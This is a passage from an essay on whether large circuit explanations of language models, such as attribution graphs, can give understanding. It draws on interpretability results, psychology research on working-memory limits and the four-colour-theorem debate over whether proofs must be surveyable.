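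Progress since then has been gradual. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the number of active features vary from layer to layer while holding the total at 360 per token. Compared with a fixed number for each layer, this raised the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008, averaged over 100 prompts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that a graph drawn directly from the model's neurons gets a perfect replacement score of 1.0 if it includes all of them, because nothing is left over to count as error, but such a graph is large. With only 10 to 100 active units, one family of transcoders did better than neurons and another did not.

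### What the graph leaves out at any size

Keeping more nodes doesn't recover what the method leaves out. The most serious omission is why the attention heads attend where they do. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has strong edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, which show that the model copied the name but not how it found the right word to copy, because the attention patterns are frozen. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph likewise traces the answer "B" back to the option labelled B without explaining how the model picked that option. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many such cases the graphs are "essentially useless". The word "National" in the acronym prompt hardly appears to matter, and they suspect this is because it mostly affects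 attention.

In the indirect object identification circuit, the S-inhibition heads change where the name mover heads attend. A graph with attention frozen could show "Mary" going to the output, but it would largely leave out why the model chose Mary over John.

Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features, although a model's behaviour can depend on a feature being inactive. Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar people and things suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know that the "can't answer" features would otherwise have been active, which the graph doesn't show. A researcher who suspects that a particular inactive feature matters can add it by hand, but finding one without such a suspicion means searching tens of millions of candidates. Ameisen and colleagues narrowed the search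 by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking only at features active in at least one of the two.

Error nodes appear in the graph, but only as gaps. In one test, Haiku refused a request to write malware. The request had scrambled spelling and capitals, and nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so it was impossible to trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder's training data probably included little text like this. This is a problem for using the graphs in safety work, because people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write strange prompts. Lindsey and colleagues also report that error nodes are often too common for researchers to trace the circuits they care about.

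### Adding attention to the graph

Later work has tried to fill the largest gap. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the fact that a head's attention score, before the step that turns scores into weights, comes from multiplying a query by a key. If both positions are described as sums of features, the score splits into a sum over pairs:

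attention score = sum over pairs of (query-side activity × key-side activity × weight of the pair) + bias and error terms

On the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that carry "Sally" to the end attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. In the multiple-choice question, the heads attend to a feature that marks correct answers, but error nodes obscure how the model computes that feature.

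The new information makes the explanation much larger. With a hundred active features at each of two positions, there are 10,000 feature pairs for a single head, though a researcher would look only at the largest. The researcher also has to find out which heads are responsible for each edge. If two features in GPT-2 small are three layers apart, information can go through any of twelve heads or bypass them at each layer, which gives 13³ = 2,197 routes, not counting detours through other tokens. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features at every layer, so each edge crosses only one layer. But this brings back the long chains that cross-layer transcoders had removed, and effects that pass through the MLPs are no longer linear.

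Another approach represents attention itself as nodes. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) breaks attention layers into smaller units called Lorsa heads and combines them with transcoders. In a two-layer model, this produced a clear graph of how the model continues a repeated sequence, but the model was too limited to show much else. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced a public tool that draws graphs with both kinds of node for Qwen3-1.7B. For each attention node, the tool lists the features and pairs of features that contributed most to where the node attends. Neither Kamath and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues report how much larger the graphs become.

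Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, measured how many attention heads, and how many pairs of positions within them, account for each edge in an attribution graph. They trained GPT-2 further with a penalty on attention connections until only 0.22% remained active, while its predictions stayed almost as good as before. Accounting for 90% of an edge then took on average 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than in the original model. Computing this for one graph took minutes with the sparse version instead of hours.

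So a network can do much the same job with far simpler attention, and some of the complexity in ordinary models is unnecessary. But the retrained network may work differently inside, and a graph of it doesn't explain the original. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", Draye and colleagues looked at the edges from a cluster of features for "large" to the output "small". Five heads accounted for 80% of the edges' strength in the sparse network, compared with more than forty in the original GPT-2.

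## How much a person can hold in mind

The second premise of the argument from size is that no person can hold hundreds of interacting parts in mind. Psychologists have found that people can keep about four separate items in attention and can relate about four variables to one another in a single step.

### About four items

The best-known estimate of short-term memory capacity is seven items, plus or minus two, which the psychologist George Miller gave in 1956. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argues that this is too high, because in most memory tests people can group the items or silently repeat them. To find the underlying limit, an experimenter has to prevent both. Cowan measures the limit in chunks, which are sets of concepts strongly associated with each other and much more weakly with anything else the person has in mind. Someone who notices FBI, CBS, IBM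 and IRS in the letters "fbicbsibmirs" has four chunks to remember instead of twelve.

Several experiments that Cowan reviews give people too much material to group in the time available. In 1960 George Sperling flashed arrays of letters, such as three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. People who tried to report the whole array got about four letters, whatever its size or layout. In 1997 Luck and Vogel showed up to twelve coloured squares for a tenth of a second, then showed them again after a short gap, sometimes with one colour changed. People did almost perfectly with three squares, slightly worse with four and much worse with more. Cowan's team had people play a rhyming game on a screen while ignoring a voice that read out digits. When the game stopped without warning, adults could put about 3.5 digits in the right place, however long the list was.

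Individuals in that last experiment ranged from about two digits to almost six. The number also depends on the task. *Four-sight in Hindsight*, Rensink's commentary on Cowan's article, reports that people can monitor about four items if they have to notice that one has changed, but only one if they have to notice that something hasn't changed. None of these estimates comes near a hundred, so which one is right makes little difference to the argument from size.

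What counts as an item matters more. Luck and Vogel also tested memory for bars that differed in size, orientation, colour and whether they had a gap, and people remembered all four properties of a bar as easily as one. The limit therefore applies to whole objects, and one object can carry a lot of information. Someone who knows what a name mover head does can presumably treat it as one item, even though its description covers where it attends, what it copies and how that affects the output.

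### Variables that interact

A list of four items is easier to deal with than four items that affect one another. In *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) therefore define a person's capacity by the complexity of the relations they can process, not by a number of items.

In the invented verb circuit, head D's effect depends only on the nearest noun, whatever the other components are doing, so a reader can work out D's contribution, add it to the total and stop thinking about it. If D instead acted only when head A was weak, and the size of its effect depended on the length of the sentence, the reader would have to consider D, A and the length together.

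The number of cases grows quickly when variables interact. If five variables have two possible values each and act separately, six numbers describe the result: a baseline and one effect per variable. If all five interact, each of the 2⁵ = 32 combinations may need its own number.

In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) asked academics to interpret graphs of statistical interactions, a kind of data they were used to. In a two-way interaction, the effect of one variable depends on another, as when coffee improves test scores in the morning but not in the evening. In a three-way interaction, that pattern also depends on a third variable, such as age. The researchers chose these problems because people can't easily split them into smaller ones. Accuracy and speed both fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and participants did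 no better than chance on five-way interactions.

Halford told UQ News (1998), his university's news service, that overloaded operators typically have all the knowledge and skills they need but struggle to integrate so much information in a single decision. UQ News (2005) later added that an overloaded worker may fall back on a simplified version of the task and so make the wrong decision. The three-step summary of the IOI circuit is a similar simplification, and it also leads to wrong predictions in some cases.

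A limit of four variables does not translate directly into a limit on a circuit's component count, though. In an attribution graph with frozen attention patterns, the inputs to a feature add up, so a reader can take them one at a time and keep a running total. The activation threshold makes this harder, because whether removing one input switches the feature off depends on how much the others supply. Attention creates stronger interactions, because the effect of a query depends on the key. A circuit with two hundred components whose effects mostly add up could be easier to follow than one with ten that all interact.

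### Contemplating a whole model

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model simulatable if a person can contemplate all of it at once. He suggests that to understand a model fully, a person should be able to work from an input and the model's parameters through every calculation to the prediction in a reasonable time.

Stepping through a calculation and contemplating all of it are different demands, although Lipton presents them together. A clerk can add up a column of a thousand figures without ever having the whole column in mind. In the terms used for circuits, such a calculation is surveyable step by step but perhaps not as a whole.

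Lipton also distinguishes the size of a model from the work needed to make one prediction. A decision tree with ten yes-or-no questions on each path can contain up to 1,023 questions, but each prediction uses only ten. Attribution graphs similarly cover only one prompt each, but many are still large. Lipton doesn't say how much time is reasonable, but argues that human capacity is limited enough to rule out some models of every type, so a long list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

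Lipton contrasts simulatability with decomposability, which requires an intuitive explanation for each part of a model. A graph whose features all have clear labels would be decomposable even if it had five hundred of them. Researchers who label features are working towards decomposability, which isn't enough according to the argument from size.

### Experiments with longer explanations

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people recruited online to do what Lipton describes. Each participant worked out the output of a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) and a tiny neural network with three units in each hidden layer. For the regression and the network, a worksheet broke the calculation into multiplications and additions with blanks to fill in. Participants then predicted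 each model's output after a slight change to one input. They could see their earlier working but had no blanks for the new calculation. All the answers were yes or no, so guessing would get half right. The percentages below are for the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had tried.

| Model | Right on the original input | Right after the change | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
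| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The 54% is not significantly better than guessing. Even the 60% is unimpressive, because if everyone who failed to complete the network's calculation guessed, only about a fifth of the participants completed it correctly. Some people spent over half an hour on it.

In a study by Slack and colleagues, participants generally took longer when a model needed more operations, but their accuracy fell clearly with the number of operations only for decision trees. The researchers suggest that people may struggle with models that need more than about 100 operations. However, the only models that large in the study were neural networks, so the difficulty may have come from the type of model. The inputs were also named only a, b, c and so on, so participants lacked the help that meaningful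 labels might give.

Length had a milder effect in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* by Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019). Participants used lists of rules about the food preferences or medicines of imaginary aliens to predict a recommendation, check one, or say whether a change would affect it. The researchers recruited 900 people for six experiments and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and took no long breaks. Going from two rules to ten slowed people by about a second per rule but had no clear effect on accuracy. The rules stayed on the screen, so participants could look up the one that applied.

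New concepts slowed people down more than extra rules did. Each new concept added about six seconds, and people took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the rules used names for the concepts than when they spelled out the definitions wherever needed. Lage and colleagues had expected the names to help, but suspect they made the rules harder to scan. The participants may also have been slower because they had only just seen the names. Cowan's definition of a chunk suggests that a name becomes useful once a person strongly associates it with its contents. Someone reading a circuit diagram with dozens of newly labelled groups may have the same trouble at first.

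An explanation can also make a mistake harder to notice. In the first experiment of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with a model's help. Everyone with the model saw the same predictions, but some also saw its formula, which had either two inputs or eight. People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, and those who saw the eight-input formula were worst.

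Participants then saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, which set the price far too high. People who had seen a formula corrected this less than people who hadn't. The result held up in a second experiment with lower prices. In a further experiment, the difference almost disappeared when a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual, so the formula had probably distracted people from the apartment itself. The comparison combines the two-input and eight-input groups, so size can't be the whole cause. But an eight-input formula is very small compared with most circuit explanations, and people who saw one predicted the model's prices less accurately than people who saw no formula.

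Larger explanations don't make every task harder. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of inputs listed in an explanation affected people's ability to tell which of two models was more accurate.

As of late 2026, no published experiment seems to vary the size of a circuit explanation and measure what people can predict or correct with it. *ConceptViz* (2025) tested a tool on twelve computer science students, but they used it to explore individual features rather than circuits. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) tests AI agents instead of people, on the grounds that explanation by human researchers becomes less and less feasible as models grow.

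Only scattered reports describe how laborious people find these graphs. The post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes its author spending several days annotating printed activations by hand before trying another approach. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) likewise describes sorting features into groups manually as time-intensive. These reports concern producing an explanation. A reader given the finished explanation might need far less time, or might not be able to follow it at all.

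### Reading a large diagram

Studies of network diagrams come closer to the task of reading an attribution graph. In *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective* (2020), Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues showed 22 people with a computer science background 42 diagrams of 25 to 175 nodes, each with two, four or six times as many edges as nodes. Participants had to find the shortest path between two highlighted nodes and count the nodes in between, or say they were unsure.

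| Edges per node | Smallest diagrams on which people were wrong or unsure over half the time |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100 nodes |
| 4 | 75 nodes |
| 6 | 50 nodes |

People did about as well as random guessing on diagrams with 75 or more nodes and six edges per node. The researchers also recorded pupil size and brain activity to measure mental effort. Most of these measures rose as the diagrams got harder and then fell, probably because people had given up.

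Attribution graphs are often larger and denser than this. A graph with 300 nodes and 15,000 edges, within the range Ameisen and colleagues describe, has 50 edges per node. Yet *DifFRACT* (2026), which draws attribution graphs for an image generator, describes pruned graphs with medians of 310 and 493 nodes as having a "small interpretable size". If that means a person could trace paths through a printed copy by eye, the evidence is strongly against it.

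The results of the 2020 experiment probably don't carry over directly to attribution graphs. Its participants couldn't highlight a node's neighbours or hide any edges, and they had to consider every route, whereas someone reading an attribution graph can start from the output and follow the few strongest edges back. *Exploring the Limits of Complexity* (Yoghourdjian, Archambault and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 152 studies of how people read diagrams of nodes and edges. About three quarters used graphs with at most 100 nodes and 200 edges, and the rest tested interactive tools that display only a small part at a time. Designers of graph tools evidently don't expect people to take in hundreds of nodes at a glance.

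### Chunks, practice and looking things up

Experts can handle far more material than a limit of four suggests. In a 1973 experiment, Chase and Simon had chess players look at a position for a few seconds and then reconstruct it from memory. A master placed many more pieces correctly than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but this advantage largely disappeared when the pieces were arranged randomly. The master had learned thousands of common arrangements and could remember several pieces as one chunk. Later work by Gobet and Simon, which Cowan cites, found that experts remember larger chunks than other players do, but not more of them.

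There is no known limit to the size of a chunk, but building a large one takes time. Cowan argues that a person can join only about four items in one step, because they all have to be in attention together. The group then counts as one item, which can become part of a larger group. People can also move between levels. Someone listing fruits may think of a category such as melons, name three or four, and go back up to another category. If a person can handle four chunks at each level, four levels are enough to reach 4⁴ = 256 components.

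Whether readers can chunk circuits effectively is less certain. Chunks work best when the connections inside them are strong and those between them are weak. The classes of heads in the IOI circuit mostly fit this pattern, but a reader who groups the components of a densely connected graph may miss important edges. Practice also helps only if the same patterns recur. Chess players see the same arrangements in thousands of games, whereas an attribution graph describes one prompt. Some components, such as induction heads, do recur, and a researcher who has seen many of them will recognise the next one quickly. Nobody seems to have measured how much of a typical graph an experienced researcher can recognise.

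People can also draw on information that they aren't thinking about but can retrieve easily because it is relevant to the task at hand. Psychologists call this "long-term working memory". A researcher explaining the IOI circuit doesn't keep the previous token heads in mind throughout, but can recall them when someone asks what determines where the induction heads attend.

Nobody needs to memorise hundreds of labels or edge weights when a diagram can store them. The tools released with Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) let people explore attribution graphs interactively. *CLT-Forge* (2026) has an interface that shows the texts that most activate a feature and lets users group features into clusters.

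A diagram helps less when many variables interact. Halford and Baker's participants had their graphs in front of them and could look up any value, but they still couldn't interpret a five-way interaction. Being able to look up the parts means a person doesn't have to remember them, but they still have to work out how the parts relate. If a question about a circuit depends on five or more components in combination, the reader needs either a way to break the question down or a chunk that already contains some of those components.

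Premise 2 is true of what a person can attend to at one moment. Even the 26 heads of the IOI circuit are too many for anyone who hasn't learned to group them. But the premise doesn't hold for what a person can learn over time, since someone who worked on one circuit for months might come to know several hundred components and be able to recall the few that bear on a particular question. Anyone defending premise 3 has to explain why that would fall short of understanding.

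## What surveyability meant in the four-colour debate

In 1976 the mathematicians Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem. Nobody could check the whole proof by hand, and philosophers began to argue about whether a proof has to be surveyable. That debate is an obvious place to look for support for premise 3 of the argument from size, that a person gains understanding from an explanation only if they can take it in as a whole.

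### How Appel and Haken proved the theorem

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour the countries of any map so that no two countries with a common border match. (Each country has to be in one piece, and countries that touch only at a point may share a colour.) Francis Guthrie noticed in 1852 that four colours were enough for the counties of England and wondered if they were enough for every map. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof, which stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found a mistake in it. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026), Kempe's method is still at the core of the later proofs.

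Kempe supposed that some maps need five colours and considered one with the fewest possible countries, so that four colours are enough for any smaller map. If this map contains a country with four neighbours, the rest of the map can be coloured with four colours. If the neighbours use at most three of them, the remaining country can have the fourth. Otherwise, suppose the neighbours are red, green, blue and yellow, in that order around the country, and consider the chain of connected red and blue countries that starts at the red neighbour. If the chain doesn't reach the blue neighbour, swapping red and blue along it leaves red free for the remaining country. If it does, it cuts the green neighbour off from the yellow one, so swapping green and yellow along the chain from the green neighbour leaves green free. Either way the map needs only four colours, so a smallest map that needs five can't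 contain a country with four neighbours.

Every map does contain a country with five or fewer neighbours. It is enough to consider maps in which exactly three countries meet at every corner, counting the sea as a country. For these, a formula of Leonhard Euler's implies that

sum over all countries of (6 − number of neighbours) = 12

On a football with 12 pentagons and 20 hexagons, for example, each pentagon contributes 1 and each hexagon 0. Because the total is positive, some country must have fewer than six neighbours. Kempe's method works for countries with up to four neighbours, but Heawood showed that it can fail for a country with five.

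Appel and Haken replaced this last case with a long list of configurations, or particular arrangements of neighbouring countries. The list had to be *unavoidable*, meaning that any smallest map needing five colours would contain at least one configuration from it. Each configuration also had to be *reducible*, meaning that no such map could contain it. If both conditions hold, no smallest map needing five colours can exist, so no map needs five.

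Appel and Haken used Heinrich Heesch's method of discharging to find an unavoidable list. It treats 6 minus a country's number of neighbours as the country's electric charge and moves charge between countries by fixed rules. The total stays at 12, so some country must end up with a positive charge. The mathematician then works out every neighbourhood in which this can happen and makes sure that each contains a configuration from the list. Wilson reports in his history *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (2016) that the final version had 487 rules and that Appel and Haken investigated about 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand.

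Appel and Haken left reducibility to the computer. In the simplest type of check, a program tests whether each colouring of the ring of countries around a configuration can extend inwards, if necessary after swaps like Kempe's. A ring of six countries has 31 essentially different colourings, but a ring of 14, the largest size in the proof, has 199,291. Appel and Haken started with 1,936 configurations and later cut the list to 1,482. The work took about 1,200 hours of computer time. They estimated that checking the output for one of the harder configurations by hand would take a person five years of 40-hour weeks.

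The list depended partly on the computers available. Wilson describes a time limit of 90 minutes per configuration on one computer and 30 on a faster one. Appel and Haken replaced any configuration that took longer with others. Later proofs use different lists, with 633 configurations in 1997 and 8,202 in March 2026. As with circuits, the number of parts depends on the method as well as on what people want to explain.

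### Tymoczko's argument

The demand that proofs be surveyable is older than computer proofs. Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked in 1937 that "a proof must be surveyable". He had logical notation in mind, in which even a simple sum can become too long to read. *Surveyability and Mathematical Certainty* (2017) interprets the remark as a condition for calling something a "proof". On this reading, people must be able to agree, just by looking at a written pattern, on whether it has the right structure, though the paper concedes that people don't actually use the word this way. *Wittgenstein, Turing, and "Surveyability"* reads the remark less restrictively, as a point about what mathematicians do with proofs, which is compatible with every proof having a fully formal counterpart.

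Thomas Tymoczko brought surveyability into the debate about computers in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979). In a passage that Habgood-Coote and Tanswell, in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, quote, Tymoczko calls a proof "a construction that can be looked over, reviewed, verified by a rational agent". The mathematician surveys all of it and in this way comes to know the conclusion. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, set out the argument roughly as follows:

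1. Proofs, as mathematicians have traditionally understood them, are convincing, surveyable and formalizable (someone could write them out in a formal language with explicit rules).
2. The Appel–Haken proof is convincing and formalizable, but it isn't surveyable, because nobody could check the computer's calculations in a lifetime.
3. Confidence in those calculations rests on empirical facts about the computer and its program, so running the program is a kind of experiment.
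4. Therefore, anyone who accepts the theorem as proved has changed the concept of proof.

Tymoczko saw the proof as a traditional one with a gap, which "a well-thought-out experiment" fills. Mathematicians would then know the theorem a posteriori, partly from experience, rather than a priori, by reasoning alone. He believed that no theorem had been known this way before. Mathematics would also be open to the kinds of error that occur in experimental science.

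Tymoczko supported the argument with a story about Martian mathematicians who accept whatever a genius called Simon tells them, without asking for a proof. If nobody can check a computer's work, relying on it looks similar to relying on Simon. But *Three Types of Surveyability of Mathematical Proof* (Lamberov, 2024) points out that people build computers and can explain how they work. It also points out that a computer proof has the same structure as other proofs, whereas Simon's announcements have no structure to check.

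Another of Tymoczko's examples, which is harder to dismiss, imagines a supercomputer reporting that ordinary arithmetic is inconsistent, with a proof too complex for anyone to understand except in the most general terms. Many people would suspect a fault in the machine before they gave up arithmetic. But they might well react the same way to a respected mathematician with a very long proof, so the example may only show that surprising results need stronger evidence.

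### Three replies

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. People survey a proof to find out whether it is correct. If they can't survey it, they may have good reason to worry about mistakes, but it is still a proof in the old sense if it contains none. Surveyability is also a matter of degree and depends on the reader. A student who can't follow a mathematician's proof has no reason to think that the mathematician means something different by "proof". Teller argued that the same applies when a computer uses mathematicians' own methods to produce a proof that no mathematician can follow.

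In the same year, E. R. Swart made a related point about proofs by cases. The cases may be simple enough to check in one's head, or so numerous that checking them takes a computer. It would be odd if an argument stopped being a proof because one more case made it too long to check in a human lifetime.

Lamberov questions whether people can judge what mathematics is like apart from human abilities. But mathematicians can know what makes an inference valid without being able to carry out a billion inferences, so Teller's distinction seems sound. The distinction leaves open how people can know that a proof is correct if they can't survey it.

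Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker (1980) answered that the computer had introduced nothing new, because calculation is partly empirical whoever does it. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper relies on having copied the digits correctly and stayed focused throughout. Mathematicians have always used such calculations in proofs. Either relying on them makes many older proofs partly experimental too, so that the four-colour theorem isn't the first of its kind, or it doesn't make a proof experimental at all, and Tymoczko's third step fails.

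The history of the proof supports them. In the early 1980s Ulrich Schmidt, a student who had checked about 40% of the proof that the list was unavoidable, found an error in the discharging procedure, which Appel and Haken had worked through by hand. They corrected it. Appel recalled an early talk about the proof at which people over forty couldn't believe that a computer proof was correct, while people under forty couldn't believe that 700 pages of hand calculations were. Dag Prawitz (2008; also discussed by Secco and Pereira) agrees with Tymoczko that mathematicians know the theorem only a posteriori, but thinks a computer's report of a proof can be more trustworthy than a person's.

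Tyler Burge challenged even the claim about a posteriori knowledge, in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). He distinguishes a justification, which a person can give, from an entitlement, which a person can have without being able to say what it rests on. On Burge's view, someone near the end of a long proof is entitled to rely on memory for the early steps unless there is reason for doubt, and "my memory is reliable" doesn't become an extra empirical premise of the proof. He thinks people can have a similar entitlement to rely on what a computer reports. Seeing the output gives them access to the result but isn't part of their grounds for believing it. Duede and Davey agree with Burge about Appel and Haken, whose program automated familiar human reasoning, but doubt that the same holds for an opaque neural network working without a proof checker.

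Burge and Prawitz hold incompatible views about a priori knowledge, but this matters little for the argument from size because both accept that mathematicians can know the four-colour theorem without surveying the computer's work.

### Local and global surveyability

Secco and Pereira complain that Tymoczko sometimes uses "survey" to mean taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes to mean checking it step by step. Surveyability can't require taking in the whole proof at a glance, since Habgood-Coote and Tanswell note that Tymoczko counted the proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem as surveyable, and that proof is over 250 pages long.

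Bassler (2006), in *The surveyability of mathematical proof*, suggested a distinction between "local and global surveyability". As Secco and Pereira explain, a proof is locally surveyable if a person can verify it step by step, and globally surveyable if a person can grasp that the steps suffice to prove the theorem. Lamberov describes global surveyability more loosely, as understanding the proof's structure and general idea.

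Lamberov observes that, by this standard, the four-colour proof is globally but not locally surveyable. A reader can learn in an afternoon why an unavoidable list of reducible configurations would prove the theorem, but nobody can follow every step of the computer's proof that the configurations are reducible.

A circuit explanation is surveyable step by step if it is locally surveyable, and surveyable as a whole if it is also globally surveyable. Checking the steps must take no more than a working life, because with unlimited time the four-colour proof would be surveyable step by step too. That proof isn't surveyable as a whole because it has too many steps, although it is easy to see how its cases fit together.

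Checking the steps can sometimes help a person see the whole. Bassler's distinction draws on early modern philosophers, including René Descartes, who advised people to run through a long chain of inferences repeatedly until they could pass from the first to the last almost without relying on memory. Lamberov adds a third, "mesoscopic" kind of surveyability, in which a person grasps elementary steps in groups. Sorting the heads in the IOI circuit into seven classes helps a reader in much the same way.

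### Showing that and showing why

De Morgan, the first mathematician to take up Guthrie's question, wrote in 1852 that a student had asked him for "a reason for a fact which I did not know was a fact". A good proof can show both that a result is true and why it is true.

A reader can check Kempe's argument about four neighbours in a few minutes and also see from it why four neighbours cause no difficulty: on a flat map, a red and blue chain can't cross a green and yellow one. Bourbaki, the pen name of a group of French mathematicians, wrote in 1950 that verifying each deduction isn't enough to understand a proof, and that the reader also has to see the ideas that led to this particular chain of deductions rather than another (quoted in Hamami and Morris, 2023, *Understanding in Mathematics*).

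Many mathematicians thought that Appel and Haken had shown only that the theorem is true. Ian Stewart complained that the answer appears "as a kind of monstrous coincidence". Thomas and three colleagues published the proof with 633 configurations in 1997, but a year later, in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* (1998), he still described the result as "not yet fully understood". Carsten Thomassen, one of the mathematicians behind the 2026 proof, told Quanta Magazine that they would really like a proof without a computer.

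Swart responded that if this proof explains nothing, then no proof by cases does. He has a point, because the proof does give part of the reason the theorem is true. Every map contains a place where a colouring of the rest can be adjusted to fit, and the adjustments build on Kempe's idea. But the proof gives no general reason why the configurations on the list are all reducible, since the program simply tried them and found that they were. Understanding the proof is therefore a matter of degree, and readers who know its plan understand some of why the theorem is true.

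Habgood-Coote and Tanswell distinguish knowing that a theorem is correct, which can rest on someone else's word, from knowing its proof, which involves understanding the proof's structure and key steps and being able to carry out most or all of them. On their account, one person can know a proof better than another, and what counts as knowing it depends on the context.

The difference between establishing that a theorem is true and understanding why also matters when people work together. If a proof is too long for one person, a group can check it by dividing up the steps, provided the members trust one another's work. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell argue that mathematicians' knowledge of another theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, is unavoidably social because so many people contributed to the proof. But if each member of a group understands only their own few pages, there may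 be nobody who understands why the theorem holds.

A longer proof can still be more informative. The 2026 proof uses 8,202 configurations, more than five times as many as the list published in 1976, and Thomassen and five colleagues needed months of computing time to find them. They looked in parts of the map that earlier proofs had neglected, where every country has six neighbours, and chose configurations that a program could reduce in parallel without the changes interfering with one another. For a map of n countries, this cut the number of steps needed to find a four-colouring from about n² to about n log n. Quanta Magazine reports that the work also revealed previously unknown structure in the graphs that represent maps, which may help with colouring problems on other surfaces, such as a doughnut's. Mathematicians learned all this from the ideas used to build the list and didn't need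 to survey every configuration.

### What carries over to circuits

Tymoczko's worry about experiments has little force for circuit explanations. A proof is supposed to establish its conclusion with certainty, without relying on observation, so it matters if part of it is an experiment. Nobody expects this of a claim about what head A does in a trained network. Researchers find and test the circuit by experiment, and using a computer to do so does not change the kind of knowledge they get.

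Surveying also does less to show that a circuit explanation is correct than it does for a proof. If a mathematician checks every step of a proof and finds no mistake, the result follows. But a researcher could find that every component in a circuit is accurately described and still have a wrong account of the behaviour, because an important component is missing. Wang and colleagues stated a role for each class of heads in the IOI circuit, yet their completeness test revealed a large gap. Researchers therefore have to test correctness mainly by intervening on the network, and others can repeat those interventions. Appel defended the four-colour proof in a similar way, calling it "easily replicable" because anyone with doubts could write a new program and run the check again.

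The replies to Tymoczko therefore offer limited help against the argument from size. Detlefsen and Luker, and Burge, explain how people can be right to trust a result they haven't surveyed. Their explanations would defend a researcher who accepts a circuit with four hundred components because it passed its tests. The argument from size is compatible with that defence, since its conclusion is only that the researcher doesn't understand the behaviour through the circuit.

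Teller's distinction can also be adapted to circuit explanations, which may be correct and complete even if nobody can follow them. This is a good reason not to say that such an explanation fails to describe the network, but it does not affect the conclusion. Teller's claim that surveyability comes in degrees is more useful. If some readers can survey more of a circuit than others, and the same reader can survey more of it after a month than after a day, then understanding may increase gradually as well. Premise 3 makes understanding depend on whether the reader can take in the whole circuit, so it does not allow for partial understanding by someone who has taken in most of it.

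Large circuits also differ from the four-colour proof in why they are hard to survey, because a person can usually check each step of a circuit explanation. If a researcher spent an hour on each node and five minutes on each edge of a graph with 300 nodes and 15,000 edges, the whole check would take 1,550 hours, or about 39 forty-hour weeks. That is a long time, but much less than the five years for a single hard configuration in the four-colour proof. A person could therefore survey the graph step by step, although few people would want to.

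At the end, the researcher may still not see how the parts fit together. In the four-colour proof, the reducibility of one configuration doesn't depend on what the program found for another, so a reader never has to keep two hundred of them in mind together. Components in a circuit, by contrast, can change one another's effects. Appel and Haken also designed their proof around a plan, and a short outline makes the proof globally surveyable. Nobody designed the circuit that way, so it may have no equivalent outline. The limits on how many interacting variables people can process are therefore more relevant to circuits than to the four-colour proof.

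Some practical benefits of surveying don't require a view of the whole. Kenny Easwaran has proposed that a proof should be "convertible", meaning that if someone found a counterexample to the theorem, mathematicians should be able to trace it to the step of the proof that failed. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell discuss this as a property many people expect of a good proof. Similarly, when a network does something that a circuit explanation didn't predict, a researcher should be able to find the component or connection that the explanation got wrong. Wang and colleagues couldn't do this when the IOI circuit failed its completeness test. A large circuit could be convertible if researchers could trace each failure to a small part of it, even if nobody could survey the whole circuit at once.

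The worry that a proof may not show why its theorem is true carries over to circuit explanations, where it may be more serious. A proof that gives no insight still establishes a theorem that other mathematicians can use. A circuit explanation is meant to show how a network produces a behaviour that people could often have observed without the explanation. If it doesn't help anyone understand why the behaviour occurs, it needs some other use, such as helping researchers change the behaviour.

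But the four-colour debate doesn't establish premise 3. Tymoczko required a survey for proof, not for understanding, and accepted one that might take a reader weeks. Bourbaki did require understanding, but of the ideas behind the steps, and people have grasped many of the ideas in the four-colour proof without being able to check most of its steps. If a large circuit also has a few main ideas, a reader might understand a good deal from those. But Stewart's complaint suggests that some behaviours may result from hundreds of small contributions with no simpler reason behind them, in which case even a reader who could take in the whole circuit might find only a long list of causes.

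## Machine-checked proofs that nobody has read

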